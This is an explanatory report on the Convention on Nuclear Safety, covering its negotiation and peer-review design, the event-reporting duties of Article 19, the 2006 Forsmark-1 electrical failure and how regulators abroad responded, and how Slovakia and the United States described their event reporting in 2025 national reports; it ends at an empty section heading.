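# Event Reporting Duties and Peer Review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

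## What the Convention on Nuclear Safety is and why it relies on peer review

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a 1994 treaty on the safety of land-based civil nuclear power plants. A state that joins must maintain a national system for regulating its plants, report on that system at least every three years, and answer other members' questions about the report. Delegates from 84 countries adopted the text without a vote in Vienna on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. In April 2026 it had 98 members, called Contracting Parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026) states that 37 of the 98 have nuclear power plants, including plants under construction or permanently shut down.

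The Convention relies on peer review, in which states with similar responsibilities read and question one another's reports. It gives no outside body the power to inspect a plant, sends no dispute to a court and sets no penalty for a breach. The parties have reviewed one another this way since their first review meeting in April 1999. Their experience is relevant to whether governments could share lessons from AI incidents by the same method.

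### Who is responsible for a nuclear plant

The utility or other company licensed to run a nuclear power plant, called the licence holder or operator, bears prime responsibility for the plant's safety. A national regulatory body, or regulator, grants the licence, inspects the plant, enforces the rules and can suspend or revoke the licence. The state passes the laws that govern this system and must give the regulator enough authority, money and competent staff. It must also keep the regulator's work separate from that of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy, so that the people who judge a reactor's safety have no stake in selling its electricity. Articles 7 to 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), issued by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out these duties.

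Inspectors from the IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation within the United Nations system, visit nuclear sites to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency has much less power over safety and is not a world nuclear regulator. As Monica Washington explained in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), its safety standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists. Other states can choose whether to write the standards into national law. From 1960 the agency's rules allowed it, in some circumstances, to send safety inspectors to projects it supported, but it never made an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in those rules with "safety missions".

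### From Chernobyl to a treaty on prevention

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. The plant was about 250 miles from the nearest foreign border, yet its radioactive material reached countries in both Eastern and Western Europe, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Safety* (1997). Because of the accident, the Dutch government dropped its plans for two new reactors. Washington describes how nuclear companies that had resisted outside regulation came to think that, without it, public opposition would go on stifling their industry. *International convention on nuclear safety*, an article by Jankowitsch and Flakus in the IAEA's bulletin, reports a speech by Hans Blix, then head of the agency, to the conference that adopted the Convention. Blix said that an accident anywhere can send radiation across borders and that it shakes public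 confidence in nuclear power everywhere.

Governments first dealt with the aftermath of accidents, adopting two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, one on early notification of a nuclear accident and one on assistance in an emergency. The notification convention applies when a release of radioactive material has occurred or is likely, and has crossed or may cross a border (Flakus and Johnson, 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*). IAEA experts had drafted similar guidelines a few years earlier, when states were not ready to accept binding ones, but in 1986, 51 countries signed within hours. The duty to notify does not, however, govern how plants are run day to day.

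The push for a treaty on prevention came from Western Europe. Odette Jankowitsch, the IAEA lawyer who served as secretary to the drafting experts, described its origins in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994). In 1990 the member states of the European Community proposed an international conference on nuclear safety, and when it met in 1991 the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention. The delegates concluded that nuclear safety needed an integrated international approach that all governments would adopt, but that enforcement belonged primarily at national level. Much of the negotiation that followed was an attempt to satisfy both conclusions.

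### Two ideas of what the treaty should be

A group of legal and technical experts, open to all IAEA member states, began work on the convention in May 1992 and needed seven meetings over almost two years. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted a broad and detailed treaty that covered research reactors and radioactive waste as well as power plants, with specific standards in annexes that parties could add over time. Some of these countries also wanted the IAEA to carry out mandatory international safety controls. This was understandable, since a country without reactors can suffer fallout from an accident in a neighbouring country but can't revoke the licence of a plant there.

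Regulators, nuclear engineers and heads of national authorities from countries with large nuclear programmes wanted instead a single text that covered only power plants, relied on broad principles and encouraged as many countries as possible to improve. The finished Convention follows their plan. Article 15, for example, requires that nobody receive a radiation dose above the national limit, which each state sets for itself.

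Washington collected the arguments against international standards. Critics expected governments to agree only on the lowest common denominator, which might fall below what some countries already enforced and so undermine their regulators. This argument is fairly weak, since a treaty can set a minimum and leave states free to exceed it. A stronger argument is that reactor designs differ a good deal, so a uniform rule could condemn a plant that is safe enough. An older plant that fails a modern standard can often compensate through the way its staff operate it.

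The harder problem was getting countries to sign. The reactors that most worried Western governments were in central Europe and the former Soviet Union, and many fell short of the principles in the draft. Stoiber (1994), the US nuclear regulator's director of international programs, told its heads in a memo, *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, that some nations feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign". Strict standards with penalties would probably have kept out the states whose reactors had made a treaty seem necessary. That would have defeated much of the purpose for the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1999) lists the Convention among the chief American policy instruments for encouraging countries with Soviet-designed reactors.

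It is less clear how close the negotiators came to adopting mandatory controls. Stoiber told the commissioners that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator at any point, which seems at odds with Jankowitsch's account of countries that wanted compulsory controls. Perhaps those countries wanted something short of a regulator with power over plants, or perhaps they gave up the idea early. Stoiber was also a negotiator for the side that got most of what it wanted. The United States firmly opposed mandatory safety standards. GAO urged the Secretary of State to reassess that opposition because the international climate might by then have favoured such standards, but the State Department disagreed and backed a convention of principles.

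### The bargain on "enlightened self-interest"

The experts still had to find a way of checking compliance that left each state in charge of its own plants. According to Jankowitsch's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they overcame this difficulty by arguing that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would do more for nuclear safety than any outside control. Every government with reactors has its own reasons to avoid an accident. Its peers, the other governments with reactors, would strengthen those reasons through pressure and persuasion at regular meetings of all the parties.

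In October 1992 the experts agreed to aim for a convention with an "incentive character", and the preamble calls the result an "incentive Convention" without defining the term. Jankowitsch took it to mean encouragement or emulation, not material incentives. This distinction mattered because China and most developing countries regarded technical help with safety as an essential part of the treaty, while leading Western countries feared a legal duty to provide it. Article 1 refers to technical cooperation "where appropriate", which creates no specific obligation. Stoiber explained that the treaty was meant to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, not necessarily to punish them for falling short. An incentive convention therefore relies on shared interest and the opinion of peers. States that had wanted wider coverage got a promise in the preamble of prompt work on a separate convention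 on radioactive waste.

The assumption that self-interest leads states to prioritise safety does not always hold, though, because a government that values safety may value electricity more. Armenia shut its Medzamor nuclear plant in 1989 over safety concerns after an earthquake, then reopened it because the country was desperately short of energy.

Under Article 6 of the Convention, each party "shall" ensure that operators of existing plants make all reasonably practicable improvements as a matter of urgency. If a plant cannot reach the necessary level of safety, plans "should" be implemented to shut it down, on a timetable that may take account of energy supply and economic impact. Washington reads this as an obligation to close the plant, but the change from "shall" to "should" suggests a weaker commitment. Washington also reports that negotiators had weakened the language for states that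 said they could not afford closures without compensation.

### What the parties must do, and what nobody can make them do

Under Article 5, each party must submit a report before every review meeting on the measures it has taken to implement each obligation. These obligations cover legislation, staffing, and the siting, design and operation of plants, and include duties to report safety events and share the lessons. Under Article 20, the parties meet to review the reports, and each must have a reasonable opportunity to discuss the others' reports and ask for clarification. Meetings must be no more than three years apart. A party can request an extraordinary meeting sooner, for example if it is worried about a reactor in a neighboring country, but a majority of the parties must support the request.

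The IAEA provides the secretariat. It convenes and services the meetings and passes documents between the parties, but Article 28 gives it no authority to judge what the documents contain. Stoiber had heard informally that the agency might ask to check all national reports for completeness and consistency, and wrote that the US delegation would object to any treaty provision for this.

If parties disagree about what the Convention means or how it applies, Article 29 requires them to consult within a meeting of the parties "with a view to resolving the disagreement", but it provides no further step if consultation fails. Jankowitsch called the provision unusual, since most conventions let parties take a dispute to a permanent political or administrative body, an arbitral tribunal or a court such as the International Court of Justice.

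The Convention is enforced only at the national level. It requires every party to have a licensing system, inspections and the power to enforce the rules against operators, including by taking away their licences. Nobody has comparable power over a state whose regulator is weak or whose report leaves out its worst problems, and even the duty to report depends on a party's willingness to comply.

### How peer pressure is supposed to work

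Washington gave the fullest early account of why such a system might work anyway. Peer review began in science and medicine, where experts judge whether a colleague's methods meet the field's accepted criteria. In Washington's account, every version works in much the same way. Somebody defines a group of equals, and peer pressure and public scrutiny then increase the penalty for failing to conform. A researcher who brings poor data before a review board can be penalized severely without a court, because the scorn of colleagues can jeopardize promotions, grants and election to honorary societies.

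The analogy is looser for states, because a government that embarrasses itself at a meeting in Vienna keeps its reactors and its electricity, while a physicist who loses the respect of other physicists may lose a livelihood. Two years before the first review meeting, Washington predicted that the pressure could still work gradually, with states adopting IAEA standards over time because they would otherwise have to explain to the others why their own rules protected people just as well.

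Washington also warned that reviewers who run or regulate plants themselves may sympathise too much with a colleague's difficulties, or go easy in the hope of similar treatment when they are reviewed. They may also soften their public statements to avoid drawing attention to the dangers of nuclear energy. Washington wanted reviewers to reach hard conclusions and name the countries concerned. Because the Convention's reviewers would otherwise work from reports without seeing a plant, Washington suggested that small groups visit countries before the meetings. The IAEA already sent teams of experts to plants for one to three weeks at a time, but only at the host state's request.

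From the start, the treaty gave a limited role to public scrutiny, the other source of pressure in Washington's theory. Article 27 makes the debates on national reports confidential. The parties must publish a summary of the issues discussed and conclusions reached, but they adopt it by consensus, so a state that objects to a criticism has a good chance of keeping it out. Confidentiality probably leads officials to admit more, but it also means that most of the pressure has to come from the other delegations.

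The drafters of the 1994 Convention built it around states with reactors. It could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including at least 17 with a reactor that had already achieved a chain reaction. By April 2026, however, 61 of the 98 parties had no nuclear power plant. This makes it harder to regard the parties as equals, because those without plants have less experience to draw on when they question a report on reactor operation. But they also have no reason to go easy on others in the hope of lenient treatment for their own plants.

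## What states and plant operators must do after a safety event

Most safety events at nuclear plants harm nobody and release nothing. A pump fails, a valve sticks, or a fault on the electricity grid makes a reactor shut itself down. Regulators still care about such events, because the same weakness may exist at other plants, where it could combine with a second fault and cause an accident. The Convention covers them in two paragraphs of Article 19. Paragraph (vi) deals with the operator's report to the regulator, and paragraph (vii) deals with learning from events and passing on the lessons. (One unofficial electronic edition of the treaty misnumbers them as (xii) and (xiii).)

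### What Article 19 requires

Article 19 says each party "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure" a list of results, so the duty falls on the state. Operators have no obligations under the Convention, only under the national laws and licence conditions the state uses to carry out this duty. An operator that conceals an event breaks those national rules, but the state breaches the Convention only if it failed to take appropriate steps, for example because it had no reporting rule or never checked whether operators followed it. The Convention does not define "appropriate", so each state first decides which steps are appropriate and then defends its decision to the other parties at a review meeting.

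Paragraph (vi) requires operators to report "incidents significant to safety" in "a timely manner", but sets no deadline in hours or days. Article 2 defines a nuclear installation, a regulatory body and a licence, but not an incident. Each state sets its own criteria, so two states can use different reporting thresholds and both comply.

The operator reports the event to the national regulator. The Convention does not require the operator to tell the IAEA, foreign governments or the public. This makes sense for safety, since the regulator can order a plant to stay shut and the IAEA can't, but it also makes the rest of the world depend on the state to pass the information on.

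Paragraph (vii) requires programmes "to collect and analyse operating experience", which includes more than incidents. It does not specify who must run them, and in practice both operators and regulators do. Someone must then act on the results and conclusions. This is probably the most demanding requirement in the two paragraphs, because a state cannot meet it just by keeping good records.

The last part of paragraph (vii) is about sharing. Each party must ensure that other regulators and operators, as well as international bodies, hear about "important experience" through "existing mechanisms". The paragraph creates no new reporting system, and the word "important" lets each state choose which events to share. Article 27 also preserves national laws that protect commercial secrets, personal data and security information, so a state can withhold details even of an event it decides to share.

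Under Article 14, a plant must have a safety assessment, the documented case that it can withstand faults, before construction, before it starts up and throughout its life. The state must ensure that the assessment is updated "in the light of operating experience" and reviewed under the regulator's oversight. If an event shows that an assumption in the assessment was wrong, the assessment must therefore be corrected as well as the broken part repaired.

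### The separate duty to warn other countries

Under the 1986 convention on early notification, a state where an accident happens must notify the countries that its release may reach, directly or through the IAEA, so that they can protect their people. Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety also covers far smaller events, and it starts with a company reporting to its own regulator so that similar events can be prevented at other plants. An accident warning delayed by a few hours could come too late, but an analysis of a faulty relay may still be useful a year later. A serious accident would trigger the duties in both conventions, but most reportable events trigger only those in Article 19.

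### How events reach other countries

The main existing mechanism is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), a restricted database that the IAEA runs jointly with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The system is older than the Convention. A committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency created it because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had exposed weaknesses in how the industry learned from earlier events. The annex to the IAEA's 2018 safety guide, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, gives this history and explains how the system works.

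Each participating state appoints a national coordinator, who submits reports in English that describe the event and give a preliminary analysis of its causes. The system then emails its registered users, who are mainly regulators and their technical advisers, though operators, manufacturers and researchers can also get access. When a report arrives from abroad, the coordinator decides who else in the country should receive it. The general public has no access. The IAEA says of a similar system for research reactors that restricted access encourages states to disclose details. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, runs a parallel system for its own members.

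Reporting to the IRS is voluntary, which is in slight tension with Article 19's requirement that each party ensure existing mechanisms are used. The two are consistent if Article 19 requires parties to take part in good faith but not to report any particular event. A state with reactors that never sent a report would find it hard to claim compliance. It would also be hard, however, to show that a state should have reported any given event.

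The system's early rules were stricter, calling for a short report within a month, a detailed one within three months, and at least one report per reactor per year. The deadlines loosened during the 1980s, when users wanted fuller analyses. More recently, the Blue Book, a summary the two agencies publish every three years, has drawn on around 300 events. If that is close to the total, states send about 100 reports a year from a world fleet of more than 400 reactors, well below the original minimum. More than 30 states took part in 2018, including a large majority of those with operating plants, so selective reporting probably explains the low number better than gaps in membership do.

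### The IAEA standards and their legal weight

The Convention's preamble commits parties to fundamental principles and refers them to international guidelines for the detail. The IAEA publishes its standards at three levels: the Safety Fundamentals set out principles, the Safety Requirements use "shall", and the Safety Guides use "should".

Two of the requirements correspond closely to Article 19(vii). Under Requirement 15 of the standard GSR Part 1, regulators must arrange for the analysis of experience at home and in other states, spread the lessons, and see that operators and authorities use them. Under Requirement 24 of SSR-2/2, operators must establish a programme to learn from events at their own plant, and a supporting paragraph adds that they must obtain and evaluate information from other plants. The 2018 guide, SSG-50, recommends how operators and regulators should do this work.

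States choose whether to adopt IAEA standards, so joining the Convention does not by itself bind a state to either "shall" requirement. The guide SSG-50 is weaker still, because even a regulator that accepts the requirements may use equivalent methods instead of the ones it recommends.

GSR Part 1 is stricter than the Convention on sharing, since it requires regulators to report relevant lessons to international networks "in a timely manner". The Convention is binding but sets no time limit for sharing. The standards still matter at review meetings, because the IAEA presents them as a tool parties can use to assess their own performance. A government that ignores SSG-50 does not break any commitment, but it may have to explain what it does instead.

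### The operating experience programme step by step

SSG-50 defines an event as anything the operator did not intend whose actual or potential consequences for safety are "not negligible". This includes near misses. The programme starts with the people at the plant, who must notice and record problems. Everyone, including contractors when relevant, should be able to report any issue, from a failed pump to two documents that contradict each other, anonymously if they prefer.

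The guide also recommends a "just culture", in which managers do not punish front-line staff for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. This matters because a near miss may go undetected unless somebody admits to it.

Operators do not report most of these issues outside the plant. The regulator decides which ones they must report, and SSG-50 lists 12 types of event as a minimum. These include obvious cases, such as a release above authorised limits, a worker's death or a declared emergency. They also include warnings, such as a single cause that seriously impairs a safety system, or a defect that could have put the plant in a condition nobody had analysed.

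The operator first sends a preliminary report describing the sequence of events, any radiation exposure and the immediate actions taken. The main report follows an investigation and covers causes and remedies. Later reports add new facts. The guide lets each regulator set the deadlines, so it does not clarify what "timely" means in the Convention either.

At the plant, a team with varied expertise screens each issue to decide how much investigation it needs. The team should consider what could have happened as well as what did. The same team, or a central group if the company has several plants, also screens reports from elsewhere. It should not dismiss a foreign event merely because the equipment differs, and it should record why any significant event does not apply.

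For the most serious events, the guide recommends a root cause analysis, which is a formal investigation of the technical, human and organisational reasons for a failure. The investigators need to be independent enough of the plant's line managers to criticise them, and should establish facts rather than assign blame. They should check whether other equipment has the same fault, whether the same underlying cause could affect other systems, and whether there are common cause failures, in which one fault disables several backups at once. If a similar event has happened at the plant before, they should find out why the earlier remedy didn't work. A moderate event needs only a search for its apparent causes.

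The manager responsible for a corrective action should help develop it and then be accountable for carrying it out. If the work will take a long time, the plant may need temporary measures. Senior managers should approve any delay to a major corrective action. They should also review all unfinished major actions together, because weaknesses that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable in combination. The regulator can require more than the operator proposes.

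Trends across events can reveal problems that no single event would. Operators should code every event by the equipment affected, the cause and the consequences, and give managers regular reports on the patterns. They should share relevant lessons with manufacturers, other operators, regulators and international systems, within the limits of commercial and security law.

To check that the programme works, the guide recommends self-assessments, performance indicators and independent peer review, and the regulator should inspect the programme periodically. Some of the IAEA's invited review missions also assess these programmes, according to the IAEA's *New Publication Provides Guidance on Operating Experience Programmes to Improve Safety*. An operator could have all these procedures on paper and still learn little, and something close to this happened at a Swedish plant in 2006.

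### The loss of electrical supply at Forsmark 1

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even when the grid fails. Forsmark 1 had four separate electrical divisions for this purpose, each with a diesel generator and a battery-backed unit called an uninterruptible power supply. Any two could provide full cooling capacity.

At 13:20 on 25 July 2006, the Forsmark-1 reactor was running at full power when a worker from the national grid company, doing maintenance in the switchyard outside, opened a disconnector by mistake. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), the short circuit that followed sent a surge of high voltage into the plant, and two of the four battery-backed supplies switched off. All four diesel generators started, but two could not connect to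 their divisions because they relied on power from the failed supplies.

The European Nuclear Society describes two separate faults. In each failed supply, the part that delivers battery power to the plant disconnected before the part that takes power from the grid, so the batteries could not take over. In addition, a protection device on the main generator was wired in the wrong order, so the plant did not switch automatically to an alternative grid line.

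The operators lost many of their instrument readings. They reconnected power by hand after 22 minutes and confirmed after 45 minutes that the reactor was in a stable shutdown. The core had enough cooling throughout and no radioactive material escaped, so the early notification duty presumably did not apply.

The event alarmed regulators because one surge had disabled two divisions that should have been independent. The plant's safety analysis covered a loss of outside power combined with the failure of only one division. Hungarian reviewers concluded that the same cause could have disabled all four divisions.

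### What the operator and regulator did in Sweden

The operator notified the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), then the country's nuclear safety regulator, ten minutes after the event, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) says only that the notification came within an hour of the shutdown. The reporting was timely by either account. SKI sent a team to the site to independently assess the event and the operator's response. Swedish rules placed the event in the most serious national category, so the reactor could not restart without SKI's permission.

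Sweden rated the event at level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale. According to a copy of the event report held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear energy archive, the event would have been rated level 1 because cooling was adequate, but the common cause failure raised the rating by one level.

The analysis soon moved from the hardware to the organisation. *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, by KSU, a training and safety company owned by the Swedish operators, found that the plant had replaced various electrical components in 2005 without adequately testing them afterwards. SKI found that the plant's operator had not followed its own management system when making and testing technical changes.

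Three members of the maintenance team wrote their own critical report, which later reached Swedish television. According to World Nuclear News' *Forsmark under scrutiny*, they wrote that the plant had dropped the standard "Lessons learned" section when it redesigned its internal event forms, because nobody was using it. This is the clearest sign that Forsmark recorded events without learning much from them. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes Forsmark operational safety review* reports that an IAEA mission later recommended that the plant improve its feedback on operating experience.

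SKI required specific repairs before it would decide on a restart. The battery-backed supplies had to withstand a voltage 30% above normal, and the diesels had to start and connect without those supplies. The operator also had to improve the control room displays and the emergency procedures. SKI gave permission at the end of September but placed the company under special supervision. The company had to send SKI the minutes of its operational meetings every day and show it the board's instructions to the chief executive on how to rank safety against production. SKI also told the government that, while this supervision lasted, it would not begin its safety review of the company's plans to raise the reactors' power.

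Work on the safety assessment, which Article 14 covers, went on much longer. In December 2006 the operator wrote the 30% margin into the safety reports for Forsmark 1 and 2. Further studies found that some rare combinations of faults could push the voltage about 60% above normal. The operator disabled certain generator functions to lower that maximum to 42% above normal, and began checking whether all its safety equipment could survive it. The 30% margin had therefore been too small, and an operator that stopped at the repairs needed for restart would not have discovered this.

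Sweden also raised the event in the Convention's review process. In *Sweden's fourth national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2007), the Swedish Government told the other parties that the event at Forsmark had shown the need to monitor how management systems function in daily work. It also concluded that Sweden complied with every obligation of the Convention. Both statements may be true, since the duty is to take appropriate steps, so a finding of compliance reveals little about a particular plant.

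The regulator also learned about its own work from the event. SKI and SSI write that SKI revised its previously positive evaluation of safety work at Forsmark. The IAEA calls such lessons "regulatory experience", to distinguish them from plants' operating experience. Requirement 15 covers both, but SSG-50 is mainly about operating experience.

The IAEA's draft guide DS547, *Regulatory Experience Feedback Management*, would fill this gap. It recommends that regulators collect findings from their own activities and from foreign and non-nuclear authorities, analyse them, agree a plan of action and spread the lessons. Governments had until 30 April 2025 to comment, according to *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI). The IAEA's transport safety committee approved the draft that November, according to WNTI's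 *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved*. By January 2026 it had reached the endorsement stage at the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior officials who oversee the whole series. Once published, it will be a set of recommendations, like SSG-50.

### What happened at other plants

Forsmark's operator realised early that other plants might share some of the weaknesses and warned operators in Sweden and Finland. Three days after the event, SKI wrote to ask every Swedish operator whether its reactors could withstand the same disturbance. Oskarshamn's operator could not quickly show this for units 1 and 2, so it shut them down. Unit 2 returned to service on 1 October. Unit 1, which had a similar design to Forsmark 1, needed extensive rebuilding and restarted on 20 January 2007.

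This was the most forceful response to the event outside Forsmark, and it came from a regulator with power over licences. The international exchange had no such power. Sweden submitted the event to the IRS as report 7788 and presented it to the national coordinators in Vienna in October 2006. Finnish operators had already met on 10 August and completed their first studies about a week later, and the Swiss regulator had made its first checks that same month. Direct contact was probably faster than the formal system, which was more useful for reaching distant countries and keeping a common record.

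The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collected accounts from 17 countries of what they had done by late 2010. Some of them made physical changes:

| Country | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Plants needed tests against a surge worse than Forsmark's | Adjusted protection settings and scheduled new battery-backed supplies at four reactors as a direct result |
| Finland | Olkiluoto 1 and 2 had similar electrical systems to Forsmark 1 | Changed protection settings and fitted voltage limiters |
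| Germany | One plant needed battery-backed alternating current to connect equipment to its diesels | Changed that plant and sent recommendations to all the others |
| Spain | A similar event was very unlikely | Modified the supplies at one plant in 2009 and added conditions to licence renewals |
| Slovenia | The event did not apply directly | Planned further analysis and the replacement or refurbishment of ageing equipment |
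| Canada | The electrical design was too different | Informed operators and took no further regulatory action |
| Japan | The design made such a failure very unlikely | Shared the information with utilities and took no regulatory action |

Most of the countries concluded that the event did not apply directly to their plants. Many had good technical reasons, such as diesels that did not depend on the vulnerable supplies. But the regulators were writing about their own plants, and some of their reassurances seem poorly supported. In Slovenia, the equipment's designer said it could not guarantee that the equipment would work properly in a similar surge. The regulator still judged that the event was not directly applicable and left the question to further analysis.

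Japan's answer is more troubling in hindsight. Its authorities wrote that plants did not have to plan for a loss of power to several safety divisions at once, except in specific cases such as a total blackout, which they assumed would last 30 minutes. Within months, in March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi for far longer. Japan could have drawn the more general lesson from Forsmark that one cause can disable several backups together, but it added no new requirement. A better response to Forsmark might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, since Forsmark involved voltage surges rather than flooding.

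A later event in Finland came close to testing the lessons from Forsmark. On 30 May 2008 a generator fault at Olkiluoto 1 pushed the voltage to about 150% of normal for a fraction of a second, a larger surge than the one SKI had told Forsmark to withstand. Some of the equipment feeding the battery-backed supplies tripped but restarted by itself, and the only significant malfunction was in the drives of the reactor's circulation pumps. It is unclear how much the exchange of information helped, because Olkiluoto's engineers had already removed the same dependence between its diesels and battery-backed supplies during maintenance between 2000 and 2005, before the Forsmark event.

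That earlier change suggests that parts of the lesson were known before 2006. If Forsmark had made the same modification, all four of its diesels would probably have connected. Germany's recommendations after the event also referred plants to an older national notice about a power converter that had switched off because of overvoltage. Knowledge of a weakness can evidently stay within one country for years if nothing dramatic happens. The Czech regulator judged the exchange of information on Forsmark to be adequate. But it told the Nuclear Energy Agency that many similar near misses never enter the international systems, and complained of too few resources to report and analyse events properly.

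## How three countries reported on their event reporting in 2025

Parties to the Convention learn about one another's event reporting rules from their national reports. In August 2025, about eight months before the tenth review meeting, France, Slovakia and the United States finished their reports for it.

Each country's nuclear regulator prepared the report, with material from the industry it regulates. The French regulator, ASNR, announced that it had submitted France's report to the IAEA on 28 August. The contributors were the electricity company EDF, government authorities and three research organisations, including the one building the ITER fusion reactor. The Convention covers only power plants, so France seems to be reporting voluntarily on other reactors too.

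The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published its *United States of America Tenth National Report* in May 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American industry set up in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, wrote part of it. Slovakia has a much smaller programme, with five reactors in operation and a sixth being tested, all run by one company, Slovenské elektrárne. The country's regulator, ÚJD SR, describes the reactors' oversight in its *National Report of the Slovak Republic* (2025).

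### What the guidelines suggest

The parties have agreed on guidelines for these reports, and the current version is the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023). For Article 19(vi), on reporting to the regulator, they suggest that a state explain its reporting criteria and procedures, including those for near misses, and give statistics on the incidents reported over the past three years. They also suggest that it explain how the operator and the regulator publish events and use the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES).

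The suggested topics for Article 19(vii), on operating experience, include how operators analyse domestic and foreign events, and how the conclusions lead to changes in equipment, training and simulators. A state should also cover its use of international databases and the regulator's own programme for learning from events.

All of this is optional, because the same guidelines give each party the right to choose the "form, length and structure" of its report. The lists of topics are only examples, and if one of them seems to add an obligation, the text of the Convention prevails. Under the guidelines, reports should also be as similar in format as possible to help readers compare them, but this aim conflicts with the right to choose, which is stronger.

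The guidelines also limit how detailed the reports can be. They suggest about 150 pages for a country with operating plants, and they favour aggregated data and overall trends, with issues at individual plants included only where appropriate. The 182-page Slovak report covers event reporting and operating experience in about six pages in total, and the NRC covers both in about two and a half.

### Deadlines and thresholds

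| | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious event | In writing within 45 minutes of identifying it | Immediate notification |
| Detailed report | Within 30 days | Within 60 days |
| Less serious events | Monthly summary to the regulator | Operators report them to INPO, and the NRC keeps a database of some |
| Statistics in the section on events | Yearly charts for each plant, 2010 to 2024 | Two "abnormal occurrences" between 2007 and 2023 |
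| Rating on INES | The operator sends a preliminary rating | The NRC rates each reactor event |

Slovak law divides events into failures, incidents and accidents. An incident threatens or impairs a safety function, seriously breaches a safety barrier, or releases radiation above the exposure limits. An accident is a release that requires measures to protect the public. The 45-minute and 30-day deadlines apply to incidents and accidents.

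The threshold for a failure is much lower. Failures include any breach of the plant's operating limits that has no direct effect on safety functions, and any other loss of equipment reliability that needs corrective action. Operators report failures in a monthly summary, due by the 20th of the following month, so a failure on 1 January might not be reported until 20 February.

Read alone, the section on events makes the Slovak system look slower than it is. Another country asked what the regulator does when a plant departs from its operating limits. UJD SR's *Answers to Questions on NR SR CNS 2026* (2026) states that operators must notify the regulator of any breach immediately. They also send daily reports when a plant passes a limit, and inspectors based at the site check these at once.

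The NRC names the two American regulations that set the reporting rules but does not list their criteria, so foreign readers have to look them up. It acknowledges that some parts have been difficult to apply, such as engineering judgment and the treatment of multiple failures. In September 2024 it issued new guidance on one pair of criteria. If operators now interpret those criteria differently, the number of American reports could change even if nothing at the plants has changed.

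The difference between a 30-day and a 60-day deadline probably matters little. A longer deadline can allow a better investigation, provided the regulator already knows about the event and can act on it.

### Why the event counts cannot be compared

In its sections on incident reporting and operating experience, the NRC reports that two events at commercial reactors between 2007 and 2023 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", an event that the commissioners judge significant for public health and safety. One was a valve failure at Browns Ferry 1 in October 2010, which disabled functions needed to shut the reactor down safely. The other was a fire at Fort Calhoun in June 2011, caused by an improperly replaced electrical breaker. The sections give no three-year count of reported events.

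The NRC presents this as an example of a declining trend in significant events, but two events are too few to show a trend. Both are more than a decade old, so they provide very little information about the three years that countries are expected to cover under the guidelines.

However, the NRC publishes every event notification and every detailed report on its public website, except those containing sensitive security information. This is more useful than a total because outsiders can count the events themselves, read what happened and sort them by type.

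UJD SR comes closer to what the guidelines suggest. Its charts show the number of events reported at each plant in each year, divided by INES level. But the bars are not labelled with figures, so readers have to estimate the totals. The scale runs to 20 events a year for Bohunice V2 and to 40 for Mochovce. The Mochovce chart has no category above level 1, so presumably no event there reached level 2. The text adds that the most frequent causes were equipment failures and staff mistakes, which are very broad categories.

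The American and Slovak event counts can't be meaningfully compared because the American figure includes only the most serious events, while the Slovak one includes minor failures. The United States has more than 90 reactors and lists two events in 17 years. Bohunice V2 has two reactors, and its chart goes up to 20 events a year. A direct comparison would make Slovak plants look thousands of times more dangerous.

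A smaller difference in thresholds would cause the same problem and be harder to notice. If one country reported twice as many events per reactor as another, its plants might be less safe, its rules might cover more kinds of event, or its staff might be better at noticing and admitting problems. The last would be a good sign. Slovenské elektrárne encourages staff to report near misses to keep them aware of risks, so a rise in such reports could mean the policy is working.

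INES is of limited help in comparing countries. All countries use the same scale, but ordinary equipment faults usually fall at level 0 or outside the scale altogether, and events that reach level 2 are too rare for meaningful statistics. The ratings also involve judgment, as Sweden's rating of the Forsmark event showed.

A better comparison would use a type of event that means much the same thing everywhere, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, or scram. In its part of the American report, INPO says that scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two consecutive years of record lows, and that INPO and the industry took corrective measures. This is fairly candid, but INPO gives no rates, so a reader in another country can't make a comparison.

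The Slovak charts are probably most useful for following one plant over 15 years, as long as the reporting rules and its staff's habits have not changed much. Even that is more informative than the regulator's summary for 2025. *Gov't*, a story by the Slovak news agency TASR, quotes the regulator's annual report to the government, which describes the year's events as "within the range of usual operational faults". Nobody can test that statement without knowing the usual range.

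### What they do with foreign events

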